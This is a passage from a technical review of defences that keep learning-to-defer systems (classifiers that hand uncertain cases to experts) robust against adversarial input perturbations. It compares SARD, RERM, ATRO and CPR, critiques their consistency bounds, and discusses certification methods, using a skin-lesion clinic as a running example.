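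Some of SARD's improvement may come from differences in training other than the loss. On two of the tasks, SARD's rejector trained for three or four times as many epochs as the undefended one, and the study mentions weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, only for SARD. The study also does not compare SARD with a simpler defence, such as training the rejector on images altered by the untargeted attack, and it reports only one value of ν for each task. The results show that a rejector can resist these attacks much better than the undefended one, but not how much of the improvement requires SARD's particular loss.

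### How common attacks must be for the defence to pay

Whether to give up 5.8 points of clean accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attacker alters a share p of the cases, using the untargeted attack, and the rest are clean. On CIFAR-100, overall accuracy in percentage points is

- undefended rejector: 72.8 − 55.6p
- SARD: 67.0 − 17.2p
- never deferring: 61.0

The undefended rejector and SARD are equal when 38.4p = 5.8, so p is about 15%. SARD and never deferring are equal when 17.2p = 6.0, so p is about 35%.

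| Share of cases attacked | Undefended | SARD | Never deferring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.8% | 67.0% | 61.0% | Undefended |
| 10% | 67.2% | 65.3% | 61.0% | Undefended |
| 25% | 58.9% | 62.7% | 61.0% | SARD |
| 50% | 45.0% | 58.4% | 61.0% | Never deferring |
| 100% | 17.2% | 49.8% | 61.0% | Never deferring |

SARD is thus the best of the three only when attackers alter between about 15% and 35% of all cases, which is a lot. In NIST's phishing example, attackers had manipulated about 2% of the pages that the detector was unsure about. If attackers altered 2% of CIFAR-100 images, the undefended rejector would be right on about 71.7% of all images and SARD on 66.7%.

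The share of images that must be altered before SARD becomes more accurate than the undefended rejector depends on the attack. It is 10% if the attacker steers every altered image to expert 3, 26% for expert 2, 42% for expert 1, and 61% if the attacker makes the system keep the altered images instead of deferring them. SARD remains more accurate than never deferring under any of these targeted attacks, even if the attacker alters every image.

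They also depend on how much harm an error does. The calculation counts all mistakes equally, but attackers choose their cases, so an error they cause may do more harm than an accidental one. If getting an attacked case right matters ten times as much as getting an ordinary one right, SARD becomes the best choice at an attack rate of 1.7% instead of 15%, and never deferring becomes the best choice at about 5% instead of 35%. A clinic worried about a few deliberately caused errors could then have good reason to use the defence even if attacks are rare.

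The decision is easier for the other tasks. On house prices, SARD matches the undefended rejector on clean inputs, so its only drawback is training time. In object detection, if precision is treated as a simple average over images, SARD outperforms the undefended rejector once attackers alter 1.7% of images, and it outperforms never deferring until they alter about 90%.

### If the attack also misleads the predictor

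A system that never defers keeps its 61.0% accuracy under attack only because the predictor in the study uses the clean image. If the predictor used the same altered file as the rejector, one perturbation could mislead both, as in a one-stage system. The two-stage study does not report the predictor's accuracy under attack. An ordinary image classifier can lose nearly all its accuracy at this perturbation budget. Finlayson and colleagues caused such a loss in a melanoma classifier with a smaller budget.

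Let a be the predictor's accuracy under attack and s the accuracy of the SARD system when the same perturbation can mislead both its rejector and its predictor. If s is at least as high as a, SARD beats never deferring at every attack rate, because it also starts six points higher on clean images. Otherwise never deferring becomes the better choice at

p = 6.0 / (6.0 + a − s)

With a = 61.0 and s = 49.8, this gives the 35% above. If the attack reduces a to zero, never deferring no longer offers any protection. The safe option is then to send every case to expert 1, who is right 53.9% of the time and, if human, is unlikely to notice the alteration.

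SARD's own accuracy would fall too, because making the allocation hard to change doesn't help when the case stays with a predictor that the attacker can fool. If the clinic's rejector firmly assigns a mole-like melanoma to the predictor, the attacker can ignore the rejector and use the whole budget to change the predictor's label. How far accuracy would fall depends on how many of the defended system's correct answers come from the predictor, which the study doesn't report. If, for illustration, s dropped to 20% and the undefended system's attacked accuracy dropped to zero, the undefended rejector would be best up to an attack rate of 22%, SARD from 22% to 28%, and sending every case to expert 1 above 28%.

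Montreuil and colleagues would answer that the predictor's owner can harden it beforehand. Hardening helps, but it rarely restores the accuracy achieved on clean inputs. The hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested were right on fewer than half of the images under an attack of this size, even though CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. SARD also calculates the predictor's cost, c_0, from the predictor's answers on clean inputs, so its rejector can't learn to keep cases away from a predictor that is accurate but fragile. One remedy would be to replace c_0 in training with the predictor's cost under the perturbation that raises that cost most. The rest of the derivation would still hold, since it requires only a fixed cost for each agent, and the rejector could then learn to send an expert the cases where the predictor is easy to fool.

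## Training the predictor and the deferral rule together against attack

SARD could treat each agent's cost as fixed because it assumed that only the rejector reads the altered input. In a one-stage system, the same perturbation can change which agent answers and, if that agent is the predictor, its answer, so hardening one of these decisions can leave the other vulnerable.

For classification, Montreuil and colleagues avoid this problem in their one-stage study by treating each class as a separate outcome. The predictor's cost depends on the perturbation, but calling a melanoma a mole has a cost of 1 whatever the image looks like, so every outcome has a fixed cost again. A system with ten classes and three experts then chooses among 13 outcomes instead of four agents.

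### Adding up every outcome within reach

The outcome-wise loss adds the costs of all the outcomes that an attacker could cause:

outcome-wise loss = Σ_j μ_j · 1[some x′_j in the ball leads to outcome j]

Here μ_j is 0 for the right class, 1 for a wrong class, and the usual cost c_j for an expert. The ordinary worst case includes only the highest-cost outcome the attacker can cause, since an attacker can submit only one version of the image. In the melanoma example, the costs are 0 for "melanoma", 1 for "mole", 1.05 for the general practitioner and 0.125 for the dermatologist.

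| Outcomes within reach | Ordinary worst case | Outcome-wise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| "Melanoma", dermatologist | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| "Mole" | 1 | 1 |
| "Mole", dermatologist | 1 | 1.125 |
| "Mole", general practitioner, dermatologist | 1.05 | 2.175 |

The outcome-wise loss is never lower than the ordinary worst case, so a system that keeps it low is safe against any single perturbation. It can overstate the damage, as in the last row, where it counts two mistakes although the patient can suffer only one. It is still more accurate than the loss behind SARD, which adds the costs of all agents whenever an attacker can change the allocation. In the second row, the attacker can switch the system between two correct outcomes, and the outcome-wise loss adds only the dermatologist's fee for this.

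### What the training loss does instead

The outcome-wise loss is also a step function, so Montreuil and colleagues train on a surrogate built like SARD's. It has one smooth loss for each outcome, weighted by the total cost of all the other outcomes. The method is called RERM-C, for regularized empirical risk minimization in classification.

This surrogate loses the advantage in the table's second row. If its smooth terms are turned back into steps and a constant is subtracted, any decision that an attacker can change receives the combined penalty for all the outcomes, 2.175 in the example, even if the only alternative is also correct. With seven classes, the six wrong ones alone add 6 to that total.

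The weights also make the scores more similar. For a CIFAR-10 image that only the lowest-cost expert of the three gets right, the nine wrong classes have a total cost of 9 and the experts have costs of 0.05, 1.075 and 1.1, for a total of 11.225. The right class then has a weight of 11.225 and each wrong class a weight of 10.225. Ignoring the movement penalty, the loss is lowest when the right class has a share of 8.3% and each wrong class 7.6%. The undefended surrogate loss is lowest when the right class and the right expert have about half each. RERM-C still ranks the right class first, but only narrowly, which may be one reason it loses clean accuracy.

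The weight on the movement penalty was again tiny. The proof that the smooth loss is an upper bound needs a weight of at least 3.46 for 13 outcomes, but the CIFAR-10 settings list 0.002. The study doesn't report the obvious check, which is to train with the same outcome weights and no movement penalty.

### Regression, where answers can't be listed

A system that predicts a number has too many possible answers to treat each as an outcome, so the regression method, RERM-R, sets the predictor's cost to its largest error anywhere in the ball and keeps the experts' costs fixed. The two-stage method had no such remedy for a predictor that is accurate but fragile. Suppose the predictor's error on a case is 0.10 on the clean record and 0.40 at worst, and the expert's cost is 0.25. Training on clean records favours keeping the case, because 0.10 is less than 0.25. RERM-R uses the 0.40 instead, so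 it favours handing the case to the expert unless training can bring the predictor's worst-case error below 0.25.

However, the perturbation that causes the largest error may differ from the one that leads the rejector to keep the case with the predictor. If the rejector deferred exactly those altered records on which the predictor fails, no attacker could exploit the weakness, but RERM-R would still count the error of 0.40 whenever some other record in the ball stayed with the predictor.

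### The cost of an epoch

RERM-C runs a separate search for every outcome. With n training examples, A outcomes and T attack steps, one epoch takes

n × (1 + A × T) forward and backward passes

For 10 classes, 3 experts and 10 steps, this is 1 + 13 × 10 = 131 passes per example. Ordinary training needs one, and standard adversarial training, which runs a single search per image, needs 11. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, an epoch of RERM-C would take 6.55 million passes. Memory is less of a problem because the method needs to store only one altered copy of each image at a time.

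The number of classes matters more than the number of experts. With 100 classes the count rises to 1,031 passes, while a two-stage system with three experts would need about 41 regardless of the number of classes. RERM-R's count doesn't grow with the number of classes either. It has four possible allocations and one search for the worst prediction, so by the same calculation it needs about 51 passes, though not all through the same network.

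### What the defence gained and gave up

The table gives the results for the defended systems, with the change from the undefended system in brackets.

| Task | No attack | Untargeted attack | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 75.60% (−7.07) | 52.00% (+24.53) | 68.67% (+48.87) |
| DermaMNIST, accuracy | 81.80% (−1.59) | 71.12% (+40.30) | 80.65% (+53.57) |
| Communities and Crime, error | 12.09 (+2.13) | 12.13 (−5.95) | 19.67 (−37.07) |
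| COIL 2000 (insurance), error | 7.39 (+0.37) | 7.41 (−4.20) | 7.40 (−0.91) |

The result on DermaMNIST, the skin-image dataset, is the most encouraging. The defence lowers clean accuracy by 1.59 points, so against the untargeted attack it raises overall accuracy once attackers alter about 4% of images, compared with 22% on CIFAR-10. But under a constant untargeted attack, sending every DermaMNIST image to the third expert would do slightly better than the defended system, at a fee of 0.125 per image. That expert is right on 71.72% of images, and no perturbation can change its answers because the study simulates them from the true label.

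On the community data, the defence raises clean error by about a fifth. Its main gain is against attacks that force bad deferrals. Assuming the experts' errors on the diverted cases were typical, attacks aimed at experts diverted about 31% of cases before the defence and 2–3% after it. On the insurance data, the defended system's error stays between 7.39 and 7.41 under every attack. The best single expert has an error of 7.41, so deferring every case to that expert would have given an equally steady error, not counting the consultation fee.

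Montreuil and colleagues also report figures for what they call the empirical outcome-wise loss, but these can't be values of that loss. The outcome-wise loss can't be lower than the error rate under an attack with the same budget, yet they report 0.75 for the undefended CIFAR-10 system, which made errors on 80.2% of images when attacked with random targets. All four figures for image data are just above the error rate under the untargeted attack, so they are probably the ordinary deferral loss under that attack.

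If so, the difference between the two is the average consultation fee, which gives a rough idea of how many cases the systems deferred. On DermaMNIST it is 0.0042 without the defence and 0.0278 with it. At fees of 0.05 to 0.125 per consultation, the undefended system would have deferred 3% to 8% of attacked images and the defended one 22% to 56%. The undefended system would then have kept and misclassified at least 60% of all images, and the defended one at most 29%.

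It remains unclear how much of the improvement has to do with deferral, because the study compares RERM-C only with undefended systems and leaves the adaptation of generic adversarial training to others. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, used generic adversarial training on ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, with no experts, and measured 85.1% accuracy on clean images and 51.6% under a stronger set of attacks at the same budget. Their network was far larger, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are strong enough that the missing comparison matters. Similarly, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that most of the apparent advantage of language models trained to abstain came from better answers, not from better decisions about when to abstain.

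### Adversarial training with a fixed price for declining

Selective classifiers went through the same development earlier. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, trained a two-class classifier and a separate rejection function against a shared attacker. Their loss is the ordinary worst case:

largest value, for x′ in the ball, of
- 1 if the system accepts x′ and answers wrongly
- c if it rejects x′
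- 0 if it accepts x′ and answers correctly

The rejection penalty c lies between 0 and ½, since guessing at random between two classes has an expected loss of ½. To make the loss trainable, Kato and colleagues bound it by two smooth terms, one for wrong answers and one for rejections. For their theory, they take the worst perturbation separately for each term, an early form of the separation that both deferral defences use. They compute the worst perturbation with an exact formula for linear models and search for it with projected gradient descent for neural networks.

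A test on one small dataset shows why the rejection function needs training too. With c = 0.2, an undefended system rejected 19.4% of clean cases. A perturbation of 0.01 per feature cut the rejection rate to zero and raised the error to 49.2%. Under the same attack, ATRO still rejected 15.1% of cases and its error was 13.1%, although it was trained on perturbations only a tenth as large. When the perturbation was increased to 0.1, ATRO also rejected nothing, and its error was 55.3%.

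ATRO's image results are weaker than they look. The CIFAR-10 task was to tell airplanes from everything else, and ATRO cut the error under attacks of size 8/255 from 32.7% to 16.7%, with almost no change on clean images. But only one CIFAR-10 image in ten shows an airplane, so if the test kept that proportion, always answering "not an airplane" would give an error of 10% under any attack. Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, later revisited the choice of surrogate loss for this kind of problem.

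### Declining when the answer changes nearby

Chen and colleagues replace the single penalty for rejection with their total robust loss, which penalizes rejection most when the change to the input is smallest. Their example is a self-driving car that reads a speed-limit sign. If the car rejects the image, a person may have to intervene. That is a poor result if the sign was barely altered, but it may be the best available if the sign was altered too heavily to read.

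Their defence, consistent-prediction rejection or CPR, starts with a classifier trained on perturbed images and adds a check when an image arrives:

1. Record the predicted label.
2. Run projected gradient descent from the image, within a small radius, to look for a different label.
3. Reject the image if the label changes, and otherwise give the recorded answer.

Suppose the attacker can change an image by up to eight brightness levels and the radius is two. The check then accepts a wrong answer only if the altered image lies more than two levels past the boundary between the labels. That leaves the attacker six levels to reach the boundary. If an image starts seven levels away, the attacker could get a wrong answer accepted without the check, but not with it. The drawback is that the attacker can still force a rejection by changing that image by only five levels, which brings it within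 two levels of the boundary.

Chen and colleagues chose the radius so that CPR rejected about 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where the radius was 1.4 brightness levels. They designed attacks specifically against CPR that search for a wrong label that also passes the check. The table shows the total robust loss when rejecting an image adds 1 to the loss for changes of up to 5% of the budget and 0 for larger changes.

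| Images and budget | Best earlier method | Best version of CPR |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.061 | 0.039 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 0.994 | 0.097 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.472 | 0.380 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.500 | 0.429 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.849 | 0.781 |

The improvement on MNIST at 0.4 is striking because that budget is larger than any used to train the classifier. The gains on the colour photographs are modest, and at 16/255 the attack still succeeds on most images. CPR also did worse than simple confidence thresholds on MNIST at 0.3 when the loss penalised rejecting larger changes more heavily (0.130 against 0.075). Each decision on the colour images needs ten extra forward and backward passes, whereas the deferral defences add no computation after training.

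Later work uses warning signs other than a flipped label. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) decides when to abstain using distances between the network's internal representations of inputs. *Learning to Verify* (2026) favours checks based on several aspects of a model's behaviour over a single confidence estimate.

### Robust answers with badly ranked doubts

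Training a classifier to resist perturbations doesn't necessarily make its remaining mistakes easier to detect. Sournac and colleagues compared six existing training methods using AUGRC, the share of all images that a classifier would keep and answer wrongly, averaged over every possible rate of keeping. Lower is better. On average over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, one recent method was more accurate than plain adversarial training (69.90% versus 68.05%) but had a worse AUGRC (8.00 versus 7.85).

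To hold errors to 5% under attack, three of the strongest methods could classify only 18% to 26% of images. A clinic with 1,000 images a day would have to send at least 740 to its dermatologists, who can review 150.

Their own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), has the network output an amount of evidence for each class instead of only its share of the probability. For each training image, it searches for the perturbation that changes the evidence most and penalises that change, measured on a logarithmic scale. This resembles the movement penalty in the deferral defences, but EV-AT relies heavily on its penalty. In one test, removing it cut average accuracy from 71.51% to 20.11%. Across all the tests on this network, EV-AT reached 71.84% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.52, both better than the other methods. However, the attacks in these tests targeted the label, so the results are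 weaker evidence of how EV-AT would perform against an attacker who also tries to make the wrong answer look certain.

### When a rejected case goes to an expert

ATRO's loss is the easiest to adapt to deferral. Replacing c with the expert's expected cost turns it into the ordinary worst case for a system with one expert. The limit of ½ on c must be dropped, because a deferral can cost more than that. The dermatologist who is right on 60% of amelanotic melanomas and charges 0.125, for example, has an expected cost of 0.525 on those cases.

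The deferral loss has no term for a rejection penalty that falls as the change to the input grows, but the concern behind that penalty still applies because forced rejections become forced deferrals. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, attackers could make one version of CPR keep and mislabel at most 4.2% of images, but they could cause either an error or a rejection on 99.6%. With an expert whose expected loss is 0.225, the loss under attack would be about 0.042 + 0.954 × 0.225 = 0.26, six times the loss from kept errors alone. Human reviewers would have more cases than they could handle long before 95% of inputs were deferred.

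The system can keep the consistency check if it responds to an unstable answer by comparing expected losses again instead of deferring automatically. Suppose the predictor is right on 70% of the unaltered images that fail the check, and attacks have made it mislabel a share q of all failing images. If the predictor labels all the failing images, the average loss is 0.30 + 0.70q. If the expert's expected loss is 0.225, deferring is always better. If it is 0.525, deferring is better only when q exceeds about 32%.

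With several experts, the check also has to test for changes in who receives the case. A switch from the dermatologist to the general practitioner could lead to a missed diagnosis, although a switch between two good doctors is harmless. Searching for each of 13 outcomes separately, with ten steps each, would take 130 passes per incoming image. That is about as much computation as RERM-C uses per training image, but the clinic would have to repeat it for every patient.

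## What has been proved about robust deferral

The main theorems in the two deferral studies are consistency bounds, which guarantee that a system whose surrogate loss is close to its minimum also has a true loss close to its minimum. The bounds don't establish how low either minimum is or whether training will get close to it, so a system can satisfy every assumption and still be easy to attack. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change a particular trained system's decision on a particular input.

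### The bounds and their assumptions

For two-stage systems, Montreuil and colleagues state the bound

D(r, g) − D* + U_D ≤ log 2 · [M(r) − M* + U_M] + [C(g) − C* + U_C]

where r is the rejector and g the predictor. D is the average adversarial deferral loss, in which each agent has its own perturbation. M is the average margin loss, built from ramps and weighted by the penalties τ_j. C is the predictor's average cost. A star marks the lowest average that any function in the chosen class can reach. The three U terms are minimizability gaps, which we come to below. The factor log 2, about 0.69, belongs to the logarithmic form of the loss that the experiments used.

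Suppose the gaps are zero, the predictor's cost is within 0.05 of the best in its class, and the rejector's margin loss is within 0.02 of its minimum. The adversarial deferral loss is then at most 0.05 + 0.69 × 0.02 ≈ 0.064 above its own minimum.

In the one-stage study, Montreuil and colleagues give a similar bound for classification. It uses the outcome-wise loss in place of D and has no separate term for the predictor. For regression, the factor is 1 instead of log 2. In the paper's May 2026 version, the proof of the regression bound stops after restating the loss.

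Both studies make two assumptions about the class of functions that training searches:

- Symmetry: if a function is in the class, so is any function that gives the same scores to the agents in a different order.
- Local ρ-consistency: for every input x, the class contains a function whose scores for any two agents differ by at least ρ throughout the ball around x, and whose ranking of the agents stays the same there.

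These assumptions are easy to satisfy. A rejector that ignores the input and always scores the agents 0, ρ, 2ρ and so on meets the second condition everywhere, so any class that contains such constant functions qualifies. The assumptions also allow a different function for each x. They therefore don't require the class to contain a rejector that is both useful and hard to attack, and they place no condition on the rejector that training produces.

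### The factor log 2

In the February 2025 preprint, the last steps of the two-stage proof give a different factor from the one stated. They show that the excess margin loss is at least log 2 times the excess adversarial loss, so the excess adversarial loss is at most the excess margin loss *divided* by log 2, or about 1.44 times the excess margin loss.

The melanoma example confirms this. Suppose the dermatologist is the only expert, so that the predictor has a cost of 1 and the dermatologist a cost of 0.125, and the rejector's choice leads by at least ρ throughout the ball.

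| Choice | Adversarial deferral loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | 0.125 | 0.125 × log 2 = 0.087 |
| Predictor | 1 | 1 × log 2 = 0.693 |
| Difference | 0.875 | 0.607 |

The first row is the minimum in both columns. The stated factor of 0.69 would limit the excess to 0.69 × 0.607 = 0.42, but the excess is 0.875. Dividing 0.607 by log 2, which is the same as multiplying it by 1.44, gives exactly 0.875, so 1.44 is the smallest factor that works.

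The one-stage study repeats the lemma with log 2 and builds its own bound on it. This error makes the guarantee look about twice as strong as it is, but consistency still holds because, with any fixed factor, the right-hand side of the bound shrinks to zero as training improves.

### The loss that training actually minimises

A larger difficulty is that neither method trains on the margin loss. SARD minimises the smooth loss, which adds a movement penalty to ordinary two-stage training. Montreuil and colleagues extend their bound to this loss by replacing M(r) with the smooth loss of r, but they still subtract M*, the minimum of the margin loss. The smooth loss cannot reach M*, so part of the right-hand side remains even after perfect training.

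If the predictor's expected cost on some images is 0.30 and the dermatologist's is 0.225, the smooth loss is lowest, at 0.359, when the scores don't move within the ball and the shares are 43% for the predictor and 57% for the dermatologist. The lowest margin loss is 0.156. The difference is 0.203, and dividing it by log 2 gives a bound of 0.29 on how much worse than the optimum the rejector can be. Always choosing the predictor would be only 0.075 worse, so the bound doesn't rule it out. The bound barely rules out a rejector whose choice an attacker can switch at will, which is 0.30 worse.

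This weakness affects the losses themselves as well as the bound. With those shares and ρ = 1, the dermatologist leads by 0.29, so a perturbation that moves the lead by 0.3 would reverse the decision. At ν = 0.01, the value used in the CIFAR-100 experiment, the movement penalty is 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.525 = 0.0016. A rejector can therefore be within 0.002 of the lowest possible smooth loss while its adversarial deferral loss is 0.525 instead of 0.225.

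The one-stage study has the same problem one step earlier, because its margin loss uses an exponential curve in place of the ramp. The lemma it relies on requires a curve that, like the ramp, is exactly 1 once an agent has fallen behind and exactly 0 once its lead reaches ρ. With the exponential curve, no fixed multiple of the surrogate's excess over its minimum bounds the outcome-wise loss's excess over its own. Suppose a lesion has a 55% chance of being a melanoma, so that the expected costs are 0.45 for "melanoma" and 0.55 for "mole", and the dermatologist's expected cost is 0.50. If the three scores are almost equal throughout the ball, with "mole" very slightly ahead, the surrogate is 0.0025 above its minimum, while the outcome-wise loss is 0.10 above its minimum, 40 times as much. If the tiny differences between the scores vary so that an attacker can reach all three outcomes, the outcome-wise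 loss is 1.05 above its minimum.

Shah and colleagues describe the same effect in ordinary classification, where Bao and colleagues proved in 2020 that no convex loss is calibrated against attack for linear classifiers. Calibration is consistency at a single input. When two classes are about equally likely, a convex loss is lowest when their scores are nearly equal, and an attack can reverse nearly equal scores most easily. A ramp loss avoids this because it is lower when one class has a clear lead than when the scores tie, even if the classes are about equally likely. Both deferral studies train on smoother losses, which lack this protection.

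### When neighbouring inputs share a ball

The minimizability gap is the lowest average loss that any single function in the class can reach, minus the average loss from choosing the best function separately for each input. Both deferral studies treat the gap as zero when the class contains every possible function. This is correct without an attacker, because a single function can then make the best decision at every input. Under attack, the loss at an input depends on the decisions throughout its ball. Two balls may overlap, so the best decisions for one input may conflict with the best decisions for another.

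Suppose two images, A and B, are equally common and close enough for their balls to overlap. The predictor is right about A and wrong about B, and the dermatologist is right about both at a cost of 0.125.

| Decisions | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each image separately | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Keep everything | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Defer everything | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
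| Keep around A, including the overlap; defer elsewhere | 0 | 1.125 | 0.5625 |
| Defer around B, including the overlap; keep elsewhere | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

No rule can achieve the value in the first row, because an altered image in the overlap has to go to one agent or the other. The best average is 0.125, so the gap is 0.0625 even when every function is allowed. Shah and colleagues explain that calibration at each input leads to consistency on average only under an extra condition, which amounts to this gap being zero.

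With one expert, the conclusion holds anyway. Take any rejector, and a threshold s between 0 and ρ. Charge the predictor's penalty whenever its lead falls below s somewhere in the ball, and the expert's penalty whenever the expert's lead does. Call the average of these charges R_s. The margin loss is a weighted sum of R_s over all the thresholds, with weights that add up to log 2. Each R_s is at least as large as the rejector's own adversarial deferral loss. It is also at least as large as the loss of a simpler rule that keeps a case wherever the predictor leads by s or more and defers the rest, so it can't be lower than D*. Hence

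- M(r) ≥ log 2 · D(r) for every rejector r
- M* = log 2 · D*, since a rule that always leads by exactly ρ turns every ramp back into a step

Subtracting gives the bound D(r) − D* ≤ (M(r) − M*) / log 2, which has no gap terms. The argument treats the agents' costs as fixed, as the two-stage study does. It doesn't carry over directly to several experts, because the margin loss then also depends on how the rejector ranks the agents that don't get the case. The gaps may be large for the restricted classes used in practice, such as small networks, and neither study estimates them.

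### An upper bound in place of the worst case

The adversarial deferral loss is only an upper bound on the ordinary worst-case loss, so even a perfect minimiser of it may be a poor defence. It is at most twice the ordinary worst-case loss with one expert, but there is no such limit with several, because it also includes terms for agents the attacker can't reach. The outcome-wise loss is a tighter bound, at most the ordinary worst-case loss multiplied by the number of outcomes the attacker can reach.

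The one-stage study claims optimality only for "the defined adversarial loss". In his thesis summary, *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil (2026) describes the framework more broadly as having "Bayes-optimal robustness". The theorems support this phrase only if robustness means a low value of these particular losses.

Shah and colleagues use a loss for two-class classifiers with a reject option that avoids the overstatement. With a rejection cost d below ½, it is

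(1 − d) · 1[some x′ in the ball is accepted and mislabelled] + d · 1[some x′ in the ball is rejected or mislabelled]

The upper bound they present on the ordinary worst case is equal to it. A perturbation that triggers the first term also triggers the second, so a single altered image can cause the full loss in the formula, which is 1 if the attacker can cause an accepted error, d if the attacker can cause only a rejection, and 0 otherwise.

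The same construction would work for deferral. One ranks the agents by cost and charges only for each increase. For the melanoma with two doctors, the ordinary worst case is exactly

0.125 + 0.875 · 1[the attacker can reach the predictor or the general practitioner] + 0.05 · 1[the attacker can reach the general practitioner]

This correctly gives 0.125, 1 or 1.05. A training method based on this loss would need its own surrogate and consistency proof, and the results for the reject option suggest that both would be difficult. Shah and colleagues proved that no convex surrogate is calibrated for their loss with linear classifiers. They also showed that losses with a quasi-concave conditional risk, which had given positive results without a reject option, fail with one. Their two candidate surrogates, a pair of shifted ramps and a pair of shifted sigmoid curves, are non-convex, and the evidence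 that they meet the calibration conditions is empirical.

### A certificate for a linear rejector

Certificates avoid these questions about losses and minima, because they concern the system as it is after training. The simplest case is the linear rejector from the earlier example, which keeps a case when the gap between the predictor's score and the expert's is positive. If w_i is the weight of pixel i and no pixel can move by more than γ, the decision can't change when

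|gap(x)| > γ · Σ|w_i|

Dividing the gap by the sum gives the certified radius, the largest budget that the decision withstands. Under a Euclidean budget, the length of w replaces the sum.

In that example the sum is 15.68, so a budget of 8/255 can move the gap by 0.49. In a case with four images, the predictor is wrong on the first two and right on the others, and a dermatologist is right on all four at a cost of 0.125. Only the rejector reads the altered image.

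| Image | Gap | Decision | Certified radius, in brightness levels | Clean loss | Worst loss at 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.90 | Defer | 14.6 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | −0.40 | Defer | 6.5 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 3 | +0.70 | Keep | 11.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.30 | Keep | 4.9 | 0 | 0.125 |

The rejector's decision is certified on images 1 and 3. The average loss is 0.0625 on clean images and can't exceed 0.3125 under any attack within the budget. Accuracy measured under a projected gradient descent attack doesn't guarantee such a limit, because a better search might find a worse perturbation.

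A clinic can also use the certificate on incoming images without knowing whether someone has altered them. If an image's certified radius is at least as large as the attack budget, the unaltered original lies within that radius and would have led to the same decision.

If the predictor also reads the altered image, the certificate for image 3 guarantees only who answers, so the clinic would need a second certificate for the predictor's label. A certified deferral is more useful on its own if the expert sees the original image or is a person whom such small changes don't mislead.

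### Certifying neural networks

For a network, one can no longer read the largest shift from the weights. Interval bound propagation computes a safe estimate layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer lie between l and u, its outputs before the next nonlinear step lie between

- lower bound: W₊·l + W₋·u
- upper bound: W₊·u + W₋·l

plus any constant, where W₊ contains the layer's positive weights and W₋ its negative ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes the method as particularly effective against perturbations limited in the maximum norm. If the final upper bound on every rival's score minus the chosen agent's score is below zero, the choice is certified.

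The interval estimate can be too cautious. Suppose two hidden units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2, and the gap is the first minus the second plus 0.1. The true gap is always 0.1. The interval method ignores the fact that the units are always equal and bounds the gap between −0.3 and 0.5, so it can't certify the decision. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains that these errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a network usually has to be trained using the bounds.

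Adversarial training searches for a bad perturbation and so works with a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training minimises an upper bound. SARD and RERM-C are like adversarial training in this respect. Their smooth losses are upper bounds in theory, if the movement penalty has enough weight, but both methods estimate the largest movement with projected gradient descent, which may miss it. Replacing that search with interval bounds would make the penalty a true upper bound, and the same bounds would give a certificate for each input.

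Randomized smoothing, a 2019 method by Cohen and colleagues, treats the network as a black box. Applied to a rejector, it would add random noise to the image many times and send the case to the agent that the noisy copies choose most often. If that agent wins at least a share p of the votes, with p above ½, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the choice is certified within a Euclidean radius of

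σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, the radius is 0.32. A change of eight brightness levels in every pixel of a 28 × 28 image has a Euclidean length of 0.88, so certifying against all such changes would take a vote of more than 99.97%.

### Right or handed off

Some certificates allow the decision to change as long as the change does no harm. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, train networks with extra "abstain" classes and certify that every altered version of an image is either classified correctly or assigned to one of those classes. In a one-stage deferral system, this would rule out errors on the inputs the system keeps instead of deferring.

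Such a certificate can succeed where separate ones fail. In the earlier example, the clean scores were 1.0 for "melanoma", 0.6 for "mole" and 1.5 for "defer", so "mole" trails "melanoma" by 0.4 and "defer" by 0.9. Suppose the scores are linear and a perturbation can shift either gap by up to 1.0. An attacker could then close either gap, so neither can be certified alone. But a kept error requires a single perturbation that closes both. If changes that narrow one gap tend to widen the other, so that their average of 0.65 can shift by only 0.5, the average stays positive. At least one of the other scores then stays above "mole" under every allowed perturbation, and a kept error is impossible. For linear scores, whenever a kept error is impossible, some weighted average of the two gaps can be used to prove it.

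Naively adding several abstain classes can produce a degenerate model, so Baharlouei and colleagues add a penalty and a training method that encourage the network to use all the abstain classes. They report better trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods. Their abstain classes resemble the "defer" outputs of a system with several experts, but in their setting it doesn't matter which abstain class an altered image reaches. In the clinic, the class could determine whether the image goes to the dermatologist or the general practitioner. A certificate for deferral would have to exclude experts who would be wrong, or account for the loss from deferring to them.

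### Certifying the route as well as the answer

*Robust and Accurate* (2022) comes closer to deferral because its selection mechanism sends each image to one of two networks, much as a rejector would. One network is certified and robust but less accurate, while the "core" network is accurate but has no certificate. The certificate for the first network's answer gives no protection if an attacker can divert the image to the core network, so the selection has to be certified too.

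The table below shows how the results change as the selection threshold rises and more images go to the certified network. The last three columns give the share of images for which that selection is certified at a given radius.

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
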